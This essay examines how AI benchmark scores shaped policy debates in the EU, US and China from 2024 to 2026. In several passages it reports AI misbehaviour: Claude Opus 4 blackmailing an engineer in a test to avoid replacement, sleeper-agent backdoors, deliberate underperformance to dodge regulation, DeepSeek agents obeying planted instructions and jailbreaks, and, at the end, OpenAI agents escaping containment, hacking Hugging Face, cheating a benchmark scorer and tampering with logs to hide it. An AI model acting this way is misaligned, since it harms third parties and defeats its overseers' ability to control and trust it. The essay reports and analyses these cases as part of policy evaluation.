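The Act's definitions fit some models poorly. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) concerns a protein-design model that produces sequences and structures rather than text or images. ESM3's developer used about 10²⁴ operations to train it, a tenth of the systemic-risk threshold. The Act explicitly lists biological weapons among the dangers it addresses, but its stricter tier applies only to general-purpose models. The paper argues that this restriction defeats part of the law's aim. The Bletchley Declaration, which had no legal force, had covered narrow AI that could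 cause harm.

In October 2025 the Commission's Joint Research Centre released six outside studies, announced in the European Commission's *New JRC collection of external scientific reports* (2025). One of them, *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* by Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), proposes a concrete benchmark test. It does not represent the Commission's position, but it shows how "match or exceed" could be expressed as a number.

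Hobbhahn and colleagues start from the observation that models which do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. They took the results of more than 30 models on four tests and used principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the combination of scores along which the models differ most. They interpret that combination as general capability. Each test then gets a weight, shown here with the results of an invented model:

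| Test | Content | Weight | Invented model's result | Weight × result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | A harder version of MMLU | 2.60 | 0.70 | 1.82 |
| GPQA-diamond | Science questions that can take an expert half an hour | 3.27 | 0.50 | 1.64 |
| MATH-level-5 | Hard mathematics problems | 2.30 | 0.60 | 1.38 |
| HumanEval | Short pieces of programming | 1.98 | 0.90 | 1.78 |

To get a model's score, a regulator would add up the last column and subtract 5.25. The invented model's total is 6.62, so it scores 1.37. For illustration, the study sets the threshold at 0.99, the score of OpenAI's GPT-4o, so the invented model is above it.

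Dropping weaker models early would save money. A model that scored below 65 percent on MMLU-Pro would need no further tests, and the next step would screen out models that score under 40 percent on GPQA-diamond and under 45 percent on MATH-level-5. These cutoffs are low enough that a model that barely cleared all three would reach only 0.76 even with a perfect HumanEval score, so in the four-test example the early steps should rarely drop a model that belongs above the threshold.

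The formula cannot determine where the cutoff should be. Read literally, "the most advanced" might cover only the top three models in the world, and GPT-4o was more than a year old when the study came out. Hobbhahn and colleagues leave the choice of reference model to the regulator, as a matter of law, policy and acceptable risk.

### Are benchmarks stable enough for this?

Critics can object that a law needs a fixed standard, while benchmarks become outdated within a year or two. Hobbhahn and colleagues themselves supply much of the evidence for this objection. They thought models might already have saturated HumanEval by May 2025, with the leading ones scoring too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish them, and they expected MMLU-Pro to follow soon. They also warn that the statistical results depend on a changing set of models and tests. A company could also make its model underperform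 on purpose to avoid the stricter tier.

Their answer is for the regulator to retire saturated tests, add new ones and reset the threshold every six months, perhaps including some private questions that no one could train on. A company that deliberately scored badly would make its own product look poor, and the regulator could rerun the tests and use its own result. They also found that removing individual benchmarks or models changed the combined score little, which suggests that it does not depend heavily on any one test.

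This is a good answer to the problem of wear. Counting operations is not obviously more stable, because the number needed to reach a given ability falls as methods improve, and the count ignores the quality of the training data. But with frequent updates, a model can lose its "high-impact" status when the threshold rises, without becoming less capable. If it could help someone make a weapon in January, it could still do so in July after three rivals had overtaken it. This problem would arise with any benchmark, because the Act's definition is relative.

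The more serious objection is that these benchmarks measure the wrong thing. Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, points out that high capability is not the same as high risk, and a model below the frontier may still be willing and able to help with a cyberattack. He proposes combining a capability score with tests for specific dangers, such as cyberattacks and loss of control, and reserving the expensive tests for models that are highly capable or intended for high-risk uses. He concedes that many safety benchmarks are immature. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, from the same collection, proposes counting users as well, since a mildly biased model can do great harm if enough people rely on it.

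Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, tried to measure how well benchmarks cover the risks listed in the EU's code of practice. They had a language model sort 194,955 questions from six popular benchmarks by risk, after checking the method against human labels on a sample of 597. On average, 61.6 percent of the relevant questions concerned a model's tendency to state falsehoods and 31.2 percent concerned unreliable performance. None of the questions tested whether a model could evade oversight, copy itself or carry out AI research on its own.

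The zero is less damning than it looks, because Prandi and colleagues chose six sets of written questions, and a written question could hardly test whether a model can copy itself to another computer. They also left out specialised tests, such as those from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, although their own survey found that OpenAI and Anthropic used them. Their total is inflated because it includes 115,700 questions from MMLU, whose actual test has about 14,000. Most of the others are practice material. Still, their conclusion that public benchmarks are insufficient on their own is hard to dispute. The evaluators who tried to get GPT-4 to replicate itself in 2023 had to give it tools and watch what it did.

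## Benchmark scores in the argument over competition with China, late 2024 to 2025

Officials in London and Brussels mostly used AI test results to argue for caution, but from late 2024 politicians in Washington increasingly used such results to argue that the United States should build faster than China.

### A Manhattan Project for AGI

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to win a race to AGI. Under the proposal, Congress would let the government sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon would give AI equipment its top priority rating for supplies.

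The Commission defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than" people in all cognitive domains, and added that they would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. These are different standards, because a system that reasoned as well as a typical adult might meet the first but would certainly miss the second. The Commission also named no test that would show when someone had won.

USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) devotes about two pages to evidence on AI models, most of it about how far behind China was. Most experts put the United States ahead. Industry insiders told the New York Times in February 2024 that Chinese companies were at least a year behind, and in April Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, put the gap at two years or more. But by June 2024 some analysts thought two Chinese models had reached the quality of GPT-4, then 15 months old, "by some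 metrics". The Commission did not name the metrics.

The Commission came closest to a benchmark comparison in a footnote about Ernie 3.5, a model from the Chinese search company Baidu. Baidu had claimed that the model beat ChatGPT and GPT-4 on measures that included more than 13,000 multiple-choice questions in Chinese, but it came behind both on a separate test from a group of American universities. The Commission was right to give both results. It was less careful in reporting that China had 40 percent of the world's large language models and the United States 50 percent, since those figures count models without measuring their quality.

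This evidence supports the claim that the United States led and that China wanted to catch up. It does not support what Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters, that "China is racing towards AGI". Critics pointed out that the long report mentions AGI only where the Commission recommends pursuing it, so Helberg's claim is stretched, at least if the report was his evidence. Critics also found basic mistakes, such as references to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and a description of OpenAI, a company, as "a closed model". They compared the report to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians wrongly claimed that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles.

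The mistakes are embarrassing but do little to weaken the argument. A defender could reply that China would hide such a programme, or that AGI is important enough to build first even if nobody else is trying. That argument rests on the stakes, and Ernie's test scores have no bearing on it. The proposal still found a receptive audience. Axios (2025) interviewed two of the commissioners about it in February and described a "broad bipartisan appetite to outcompete China".

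### DeepSeek's scores

By then Washington had much better evidence of Chinese progress. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou, released R1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. DeepSeek compared it with o1, then OpenAI's main model of this kind.

| Test | Content | R1 (%) | o1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 30 problems from an American school mathematics competition | 79.8 | 79.2 |
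| MATH-500 | 500 competition mathematics problems | 97.3 | 96.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairs to real software | 49.2 | 48.9 |
| Codeforces | Programming contests, as a percentile of human entrants | 96.3 | 96.6 |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | 90.8 | 91.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | Hard multiple-choice science questions | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 30.1 | 47.0 |

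R1 and o1 performed nearly equally on the first four tests. R1's lead on the AIME amounts to less than a fifth of one problem. R1 trailed o1 on science and was far behind on simple factual questions. DeepSeek claimed only that R1 was comparable to o1 on reasoning tasks, which summarizes the results accurately. DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's publications because o1 was hard to use from mainland China, so each company had in effect tested its own model.

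The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), later ran its own tests of DeepSeek's R1. R1 scored 72.6 percent on GPQA, slightly more than DeepSeek had claimed. On SWE-bench Verified it scored only 25.4 percent, about half of DeepSeek's figure, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*.

Some of that gap comes from CAISI's method, which tends to produce lower scores on this test than other evaluators get. GPT-5 scored about 12 points lower with CAISI than with OpenAI, while R1 scored 24 points lower than with DeepSeek. DeepSeek had led R1 through a fixed series of steps, whereas CAISI made each model work through the software without set steps, and R1 was evidently much worse at that. If a senator heard in January that R1 equalled o1 at software engineering, the result was true but covered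 only a narrow kind of software engineering.

The claim that "China has caught up" went even further beyond the evidence. OpenAI had announced a stronger model, o3, in December and reported that it scored 87.7 percent on GPQA Diamond, 16 points above R1. OpenAI had not yet released o3, so R1 could match its available models without matching its best system.

### What $5.6 million paid for

The cost figure caused more alarm than the scores. According to many news reports, DeepSeek had built R1 for less than $6 million, while American companies were spending billions. The number came from DeepSeek's December 2024 paper on V3, the general model from which it then made R1. Training V3 took 2.788 million hours of work by Nvidia H800 chips, and DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 an hour:

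2,788,000 × $2 = $5,576,000.

DeepSeek stated that this figure covered only the final training run, not earlier research and experiments. The figure also excluded salaries and the purchase of the 2,048 chips used for the run, which would cost about $61 million at an illustrative $30,000 each. It did not include R1's additional training either, which DeepSeek later put at $294,000.

DeepSeek's own statement was therefore faithful, but the popular version exaggerated the gap by comparing one training run with the whole budgets of American companies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, offered a fairer comparison that January, writing that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. He had an interest in downplaying DeepSeek's achievement. Even on his figures, though, a Chinese company had trained a model of roughly similar quality some months later for several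 times less money.

R1 was also cheap to use. DeepSeek charged $2.19 for a million tokens (pieces of words) of output, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1. Just Security, an online journal on security policy, was referring to these prices when it wrote that R1 appeared to match o1 "at a fraction of the cost per token". People often confused the price to customers with the cost of training the model.

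### One number, several lessons

On 27 January Nvidia lost more market value in a day than any American company ever had. Marc Andreessen, a technology investor, had just called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States in 1957. The USCC had reported that Chinese commentators used the same phrase in 2017, when Google's AlphaGo beat China's best Go player. President Trump called DeepSeek a wake-up call for American industry and welcomed the prospect of spending less on AI.

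Howard Lutnick, Trump's nominee for commerce secretary, was harsher at his confirmation hearing two days later. He said he did not believe DeepSeek had built its models fairly, and that it had bought large numbers of Nvidia chips and found ways around export controls. In April the House committee on competition with China made similar accusations in a report on DeepSeek and added that the company had probably copied abilities from American models without permission.

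The low cost could thus suggest that export controls were pointless, if DeepSeek needed few chips, or that they needed tightening, if it secretly had many. Just Security rejected the first argument as misleading, because a more efficient method makes each additional chip more valuable. That objection is sound, but the training cost alone cannot settle the question. DeepSeek reported using H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023, so R1 was a poor test of the stricter rules that followed.

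Some witnesses were more careful. At a House science subcommittee hearing on DeepSeek in April, Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, treated whether this was a "Sputnik moment" as an open question. Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, compared how openly DeepSeek and other developers reported their data and evaluations. Her testimony was more unusual, because most participants in the debate accepted the published scores and went straight to how America should respond.

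Yujia He, who studies technology policy at the University of Kentucky, thought R1 was perhaps not as superior as it had first appeared. She also noted that the administration responded to it by calling for American leadership, even as it froze federal grants and cut funding for the National Science Foundation.

### Altman returns to the Senate

Sam Altman testified again on 8 May 2025, this time to the Senate Commerce Committee alongside executives from Microsoft, the chipmaker AMD and the data-centre company CoreWeave. He had suggested licensing the most capable models in his 2023 testimony, but now said that making developers have their systems vetted before release would be "disastrous".

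*A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, by Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), cuts about 80 percent of the proceedings and paraphrases most of the rest. It includes no test scores from the opening statements or the questions of the first ten or so senators. Mowshowitz may have cut some, but the exchanges he kept show that speakers had little need for scores when discussing competition with China. When Ted Cruz, the chair, asked who was winning, Altman replied, in Mowshowitz's paraphrase, that American models were the best, though not by a huge amount of time. Microsoft's Brad Smith also thought the race was close.

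Eric Schmitt, a Republican from Missouri, had heard that China was two to six months behind in language models, but he gave no source. Such estimates depend on which models and tests one compares. His figure was defensible if he meant R1, which came out four months after OpenAI's first preview of o1 and matched the full version on several tests. But Amodei had put V3 closer to American models that were seven to ten months old.

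Senator Amy Klobuchar came closest to asking for a benchmark when she asked which evaluations OpenAI used for hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact. Altman answered, as thezvi paraphrased it, that they were getting much better and that users were smart enough to cope. Three weeks earlier, however, OpenAI had published results showing that o3 gave false answers 33 percent of the time on PersonQA, a set of questions about public figures, compared with 16 percent for o1. o3 also gave more correct answers, because it attempted more questions. Altman was right over a longer period, since GPT-4 had made fewer factual errors than GPT-3.5, but the PersonQA result was the relevant one for a question about current models.

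In February, OpenAI had also reported that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats, a finding that bore directly on whether anyone should vet models before release. The hearing had almost no discussion of catastrophic risks, according to thezvi, whose summary is strongly critical of both Altman and the senators. Even so, the contrast with 2023 is clear, because the companies' own evidence of danger had grown stronger since then.

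### Blackmail and an eating disorder blog

The House committee on China heard more about tests on 25 June, when Jack Clark, Anthropic's head of policy, testified with the security experts Thomas Mahnken and Mark Beall. According to thezvi's *Congress Asks Better Questions*, Clark told members that AI resembling "a country of geniuses in a data center" could be built by late 2026 or early 2027. He presented this as his belief and cited no test result for it in the opening statement as quoted there.

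Clark brought up a test of Anthropic's own model, and Neal Dunn, a Republican from Florida, returned to it. Anthropic had Claude Opus 4 act as an assistant at an invented company, where emails revealed that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. The model often threatened to expose the affair, doing so in 84 percent of runs even when the emails described its replacement as more capable and similar in values. Anthropic had deliberately left the model few options other than blackmail or accepting replacement, so the figure does not estimate how often blackmail would happen in ordinary use.

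Dunn described the result as an attempt to "blackmail the chief engineer" in a test, but did not mention that the test's design made blackmail likely. He also asked about "sleeper agents", models that behave well until a particular signal sets them off. In the experiment that used this term, researchers had deliberately trained the behaviour into the models and found that standard safety training failed to remove it. Clark replied that Anthropic published such findings and that more testing would help. Dunn answered, "I'm not sure I feel a lot better."

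Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat, showed Claude refusing to write a blog post that promoted eating disorders and DeepSeek agreeing to write one. He then got Clark to agree that DeepSeek made no safety interventions beyond those the Chinese Communist Party required. The demonstration was a fair example of a difference between two products, but one prompt per model cannot support such a broad claim, and Clark's agreement is weaker evidence because his company competes with DeepSeek.

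Ritchie Torres, a Democrat from New York, argued that the first country to reach superintelligence would probably set the rules for the rest of the world, and asked Clark about the USCC's proposal and its comparison to the Manhattan Project. Clark agreed with building superintelligence in America but noted that private companies were doing the work, not the government. Beall, who had warned that a race to superintelligence might end badly for everyone, told another member that export controls take time to work, which was a better reply to the DeepSeek panic than most of what politicians said in January.

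### The government tests DeepSeek

In September the administration published its own comparison. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compares three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, some public and some that CAISI had built with universities and other agencies. The American models were OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. Of these, only gpt-oss is open-weight like the DeepSeek models, meaning anyone can download and modify it.

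NIST later printed many of the scores side by side. V3.1 was the best of the DeepSeek models.

| Test (% solved) | DeepSeek V3.1 | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (cyber) | 36.7 | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 |
| Cybench (cyber) | 40.0 | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 54.8 | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 89.0 | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 |
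| MMMLU (MMLU in several languages) | 82.2 | 87.7 | 83.8 | 77.7 |
| GPQA (science) | 79.3 | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 86.2 | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 77.6 | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 |

The best American model beat DeepSeek V3.1 on every test in the table, with a lead that ranged from very large in hacking to almost nothing in general knowledge. But much of the lead was due to GPT-5. V3.1 beat Claude Opus 4 on three of the eight tests and gpt-oss on six.

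Lutnick, now commerce secretary, said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind", and that the result showed why relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The first claim holds for the cyber tests but is overstated as a general one, since "far behind" does not describe 89.0 against 90.2. The second is also overstated, because CAISI had tested the models of only one Chinese company, which revealed nothing about AI from other countries. CAISI was more modest, describing the results as preliminary and endorsing no system, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site.

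Some reports of the evaluation claimed more than it found. According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models outperformed DeepSeek's in all tests, generally by 20 to 80 percent, and cost about 35 percent less to run. The claim about all tests is wrong, as Opus 4's mathematics scores show. The range of 20 to 80 percent fits only the software and hacking tests. On SWE-bench Verified, the best American model solved 66.7 percent of tasks and V3.1 solved 54.8 percent, a lead of 12 percentage points, or 22 percent in relative terms. On general knowledge, the relative lead was about 1 percent.

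The 35 percent figure is based on one U.S. model, which Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies as GPT-5-mini, a smaller and cheaper version of GPT-5 that performed about as well as V3.1. This is a sensible way to compare costs, because a buyer wants the cheapest model that can do the job. But CAISI wrote in its heading that DeepSeek's models cost more than "comparable U.S. models", although the figure came from a comparison with only one.

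CAISI's security results were more worrying for anyone who used DeepSeek:

- Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than leading American models to obey malicious instructions planted in their work.
- That model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when evaluators used a common trick to get round its safeguards, compared with 8 percent for the American models.
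- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives.

The second result gives both rates and is the most informative. It quantifies the kind of difference that Krishnamoorthi had shown with a single prompt. The first result, like Altman's "82 percent less likely" in 2023, gives no base rate.

Eric Hartford, who develops open models, objected in *The Demonization of DeepSeek* that NIST had found no malicious code, hidden backdoors or data theft in DeepSeek's models. He is right on the facts, and the point matters because Lutnick's phrase "adversary AI" suggests deliberate sabotage. But his objection does not address the security results, because a model that is easy to hijack puts its users at risk whether its maker was hostile or careless.

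CAISI's evaluation is weaker in its choice of Chinese models. CAISI tested only DeepSeek, although by September 2025 Alibaba's Qwen was the most downloaded family of open models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. That December, Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) looked at the wider field in *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford policy brief, and wrote that Chinese models "seem to have caught up or even pulled ahead". On Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote for the better of two answers, 22 Chinese models ranked above gpt-oss, the best American open model.

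That is true of the votes, but on another index in the same brief, which combines ten evaluations, only three of those Chinese models scored higher than gpt-oss. American and Chinese officials could each cite the count that favors their country, three or 22. "Pulled ahead" is fair as a description of open-model downloads, but it exaggerates ability at the frontier, where the best closed American models still led on CAISI's tests. Meinhardt and colleagues warn that developers can game the voting and that self-reported scores often differ from independent ones.

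The cost finding soon expired. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, published in May 2026, the new Chinese model was cheaper than the closest American one on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI also estimated how far behind it was. It treated each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as an exam question with a difficulty δ, and assumed that the chance of a correct answer is

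p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI estimated each model's ability from its results, on a scale where a model has an even chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. By this estimate, V4 matched GPT-5, which was about eight months old. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to publish, V4 appeared to match models only two months old. CAISI's estimate deserves more weight because it fixed its list of tests in advance and included some that nobody outside could train on, although the agency's declared mission is to advance American leadership. A month later, in June 2026, Senator Ted Budd (2026) still cited the September 2025 evaluation in a letter about the government's capacity to test frontier AI.

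### What "PhD-level" refers to

The phrase "PhD-level" shaped talk about AI in 2025 more than any percentile did. It mostly comes from GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A), a test that David Rein and colleagues published in November 2023. The test has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four options, written by people who had a PhD in the subject or were working towards one.

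Other experts in the same field got 65 percent right. Skilled people from different fields got 34 percent, even with unlimited web access and more than half an hour per question on average, which is why the test is called Google-proof. GPQA Diamond, the version that companies usually report, is a subset of 198 questions that experts tended to answer correctly and people from other fields did not. OpenAI recruited its own experts with PhDs to take it, and they averaged about 70 percent.

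When o1 outscored experts with PhDs on GPQA in September 2024, OpenAI sensibly cautioned that the model was better at some problems a PhD would be expected to solve, not more capable than a PhD in all respects. Sam Altman dropped that caveat at the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025, when he compared using the model to talking to a PhD-level expert in any subject. The comparison is a stretch, because GPQA covers three sciences and lists the correct answer to every question among the options. It also doesn't measure the skills people spend years practising for a doctorate, such as choosing a research question, designing a study and working out why it failed.

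John Bailey (2025), a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, used the test more carefully in *AI and the Future of Learning*, his testimony to the Senate's health and education committee on 9 October. He said that GPT-4 had "barely exceeded random guessing" on PhD-level science questions two years earlier, and that GPT-5 had reached 85 percent and outperformed human experts. He described the questions, not the model, as PhD-level, and CAISI's figure for GPT-5 was 86.9 percent. This part of his claim is close to accurate, though he didn't mention that the questions were multiple-choice or say who the experts were.

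He put the starting score too low. Rein and colleagues reported about 39 percent for GPT-4, above both the 25 percent expected from guessing and the score of skilled non-experts with web access. The improvement since then was so large that exaggerating it added little to his argument. It was also not purely American, since DeepSeek's R1 had narrowly outscored OpenAI's experts too.

Bailey made a clearer mistake with METR, the non-profit evaluator. He described its results as an "attention span", the time for which an AI system can reliably stay on task, and told senators that it was doubling about every seven months. He was right about the rate, and that AI systems were quickly becoming able to do longer tasks, but he misdescribed the measure. METR measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person, and its headline figure is the length at which the AI system succeeds half the time. An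 AI agent might finish a two-hour task in ten minutes, or fail at it half the time.

Bailey distinguished more clearly than most witnesses in these years between what a benchmark score measured and what the committee needed to know. He argued that tests such as MMLU and GPQA show whether a model knows the answer, but not whether it can teach. If a pupil writes that 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5, a good tutor sees that the pupil has added the numerators and denominators separately, and does not simply supply 5/6. Bailey asked federal agencies to help build tests of that skill.

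### Strategies without scores

Governments wrote several major AI policies in 2025, and one might expect test results to feature in them. They hardly do.

| Document | Claim about AI | Test result given |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Opportunities Action Plan (January) | AI increasingly matches or surpasses people "across a range of tasks" | None |
| Paris summit statement (February) | AI's rapid development is "a major paradigm shift" | None |
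| US AI Action Plan (July) | AI will bring new drugs and materials, and breakthroughs in science and mathematics | None |
| China's "AI Plus" policy (August) | AI should spread through industry, research, public services and daily life | None |

The British claim comes closest to a statement of human parity. By January 2025 it was easy to support, for example with o1's results in science and mathematics, but the plan doesn't specify which tasks or which people it is comparing. It relies more on inputs, noting that the leading models of 2024 were trained with 10,000 times more computing power than those of 2019. That is a reason to expect better models, but it doesn't measure what they can do. The plan was less rigorous than the British papers for Bletchley, which had tried to set out the evidence and its limits, but it also had a different purpose, which was to attract investment.

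In Paris, as at Bletchley, the evidence was in a separate document from the summit statement. Bengio's first full *International AI Safety Report*, published two weeks before the summit, included a late note saying that o3 outperformed many, but not all, human experts on some of the hardest tests of programming and scientific reasoning. The statement dealt mainly with access, sustainability and jobs, and included none of these results. China and India were among its roughly 60 signatories, but the United States and Britain declined to sign.

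The American plan is the most ambitious of the four about what AI will do, and most of its claims are forecasts. One of its examples, reading ancient scrolls once thought unreadable, had a real basis, because researchers had already used machine learning to recover passages from a papyrus that Vesuvius burned in AD 79. The plan also gave the government a serious role in testing. It called for more research on evaluation and, as NIST explained, directed CAISI to assess leading Chinese models, which led to the DeepSeek report two months later.

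China's policy sets targets for the use of AI rather than its capability. It calls for new kinds of smart devices and AI agents to reach more than 70 percent of their potential uptake by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. The policy builds on the "AI+" initiative that Premier Li Qiang announced in March 2024, which the USCC itself described as a plan to modernise traditional industries with digital technology. The policy offers little support for the USCC's portrayal of the Chinese state as racing to build AGI first, although public documents are weak evidence of a government's private intentions, and Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, openly say they want to build AGI.

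## Task length, automated research and incidents in the debates of 2026

By 2026, exam scores were of little use in policy arguments because the leading models had come close to full marks on most of the older tests. Witnesses instead cited how long a task AI agents could finish and how much of the work of AI development they now did. Witnesses could also cite a case, unavailable to those who testified to the Senate in 2023, in which AI agents had broken into another company's computers.

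### How METR measures the length of a task

METR's measure, which John Bailey had described to senators as an "attention span", is called a time horizon. It is the length of task, in a skilled person's working time, that an AI agent completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent. METR times people on a large set of tasks, most of them in programming, and has AI agents attempt the same tasks. Agents finish nearly all the short ones and few of the very long ones, so METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results. If t is the time a person needs and h is the agent's time horizon, the chance of success is

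p = 1 / (1 + e^−β(ln h − ln t)),

where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When a task is exactly as long as the horizon, the exponent is zero and the chance is one half. The curve belongs to the same family as the one CAISI used to rate DeepSeek V4, but METR takes each task's difficulty from human working time.

METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50 percent success and 25 minutes for 80 percent, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*, a forum thread. On the curve of success rate against task length drawn from those two points, GPT-5 would complete about 36 percent of tasks twice as long as its 50 percent horizon and about 64 percent of tasks half as long.

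The seven-month doubling that Bailey cited came from METR's first chart, from March 2025. Progress then sped up. That August, ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, calculated a doubling time of roughly 135 days for the year to date, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 over the longer run. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay from mid-2026, puts the current doubling time at about four months. Its examples are three of the company's own models, which managed tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, an hour and a half a year later, and twelve hours a year after that. This 180-fold rise in two years amounts to a doubling every 3.2 months, which is faster than the essay's four-month trend, but one company's models need not improve at the same rate as the best models in the field.

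The individual estimates are also uncertain. METR first estimated 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, the last of those three models, with a 95 percent range of 6 to 98 hours. The range was wide because the model could do most of the tasks METR had. For its successor, Claude Mythos Preview, METR reported only "at least" 16 hours, near the limit of what it could measure without new tasks.

METR introduced the new tasks in its update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks it estimates would take people far longer, and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially. The same article attributes the four-month doubling to the original chart, which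 had shown seven months, so a legislator who relied on the article would have the current pace right but would not know that progress had sped up.

### What the chart leaves out

Optimists took METR's chart as a sign that AGI was near and safety campaigners took it as a sign of catastrophe, according to The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), and some executives changed their companies' strategy in response. The chart covers programming and AI research. It does not measure how many jobs AI can do or how likely an AI takeover is, so it does not support any of these conclusions by itself. Sydney Von Arx, a member of METR's technical staff, told MIT Technology Review that people were "reading too much into the graph", as the journalist Derek Thompson reported.

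Critics have most often objected to the 50 percent success rate. In the discussion around Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the objection is that the usefulness of this rate depends on whether someone checks the output. A researcher who checks every result can keep the good half and discard the rest, but a company that sends the output straight to customers needs a success rate between 95 and 99.9 percent.

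METR cannot easily publish a 99 percent horizon to meet this objection. METR (2026) explained in a note on the measure's limitations that it would need about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of length, and almost none of them could be faulty. If 2 percent of the tasks were broken, no model could pass more than 98 percent, and every model's 99 percent horizon would be zero. The estimate of about half a minute obtained by extending GPT-5's curve is unreliable because it lies too far from the data used to fit the curve.

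Companies might also train for the test. *How to game the METR plot* points out that an important part of the original chart, covering tasks of a few hours, depended on only 14 tasks. Most of the candidates for those 14 were security puzzles and machine-learning exercises whose descriptions were public. A developer could buy similar practice material, and OpenAI had said publicly that it was targeting these skills. Such training would really improve the model at security puzzles, but it would exaggerate the model's progress at everything else. METR's later tasks are harder to train for in this way.

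Test tasks also differ from jobs. The writer Benjamin Todd, who called METR's chart the most important graph in AI, stressed that most valuable work is not made up of well-defined, hour-long tasks. METR agrees that its tasks are self-contained, whereas a person who works on something for three months usually has to deal with colleagues, so it is unclear what a three-month horizon would allow an AI system to do.

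METR tested this weakness in the November update by asking models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America reported that Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist often sceptical of AI claims, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results. The first result would be easier to interpret with a human baseline, since experts also reject many of their colleagues' proposals. But it is consistent with the companies' own reports that their systems are better at carrying out research than at choosing what to research.

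### A safety report and a summit

The second International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio's international panel published in February 2026, said in its summary that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. This number is much lower than METR's headline figures because it is for reliable completion, while METR's require success only half the time. The panel's version is faithful because it specifies the kind of task and indicates the level of reliability. It was also the less dramatic of the two numbers available.

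The report was background for the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi later that month. The leaders' declaration focused on access to AI, skills and economic development. Like the declarations from Bletchley, Seoul and Paris, it contained no test scores or task lengths. Companies at the summit made a separate voluntary promise to improve the testing of their models in more languages and local settings. This promise was closer to Senator Alex Padilla's 2023 question to Sam Altman about neglected languages than to METR's chart.

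### The hearing of 30 September 2026

Senator Josh Hawley cited a study of opinion prediction at the Senate's first AI oversight hearing in 2023. In September 2026 he chaired a hearing that the Senate Committee on Homeland Security & Governmental Affairs lists as *Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks* (2026). It concerned an incident rather than a benchmark score. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. By August, members of Congress were demanding testimony about this and similar escapes, according to *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* (2026), an OECD incident database entry with an AI-written summary.

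Chris Painter, METR's president, said OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a cybersecurity evaluation. Roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack, as Liu (2026) reported in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*. The agents found ways to cheat, then spent days trying to conceal it, partly by interfering with logs. Painter called the break-in "an offshoot" of this larger effort, which the news site Semafor described as an attempt to fool the program that scored the benchmark.

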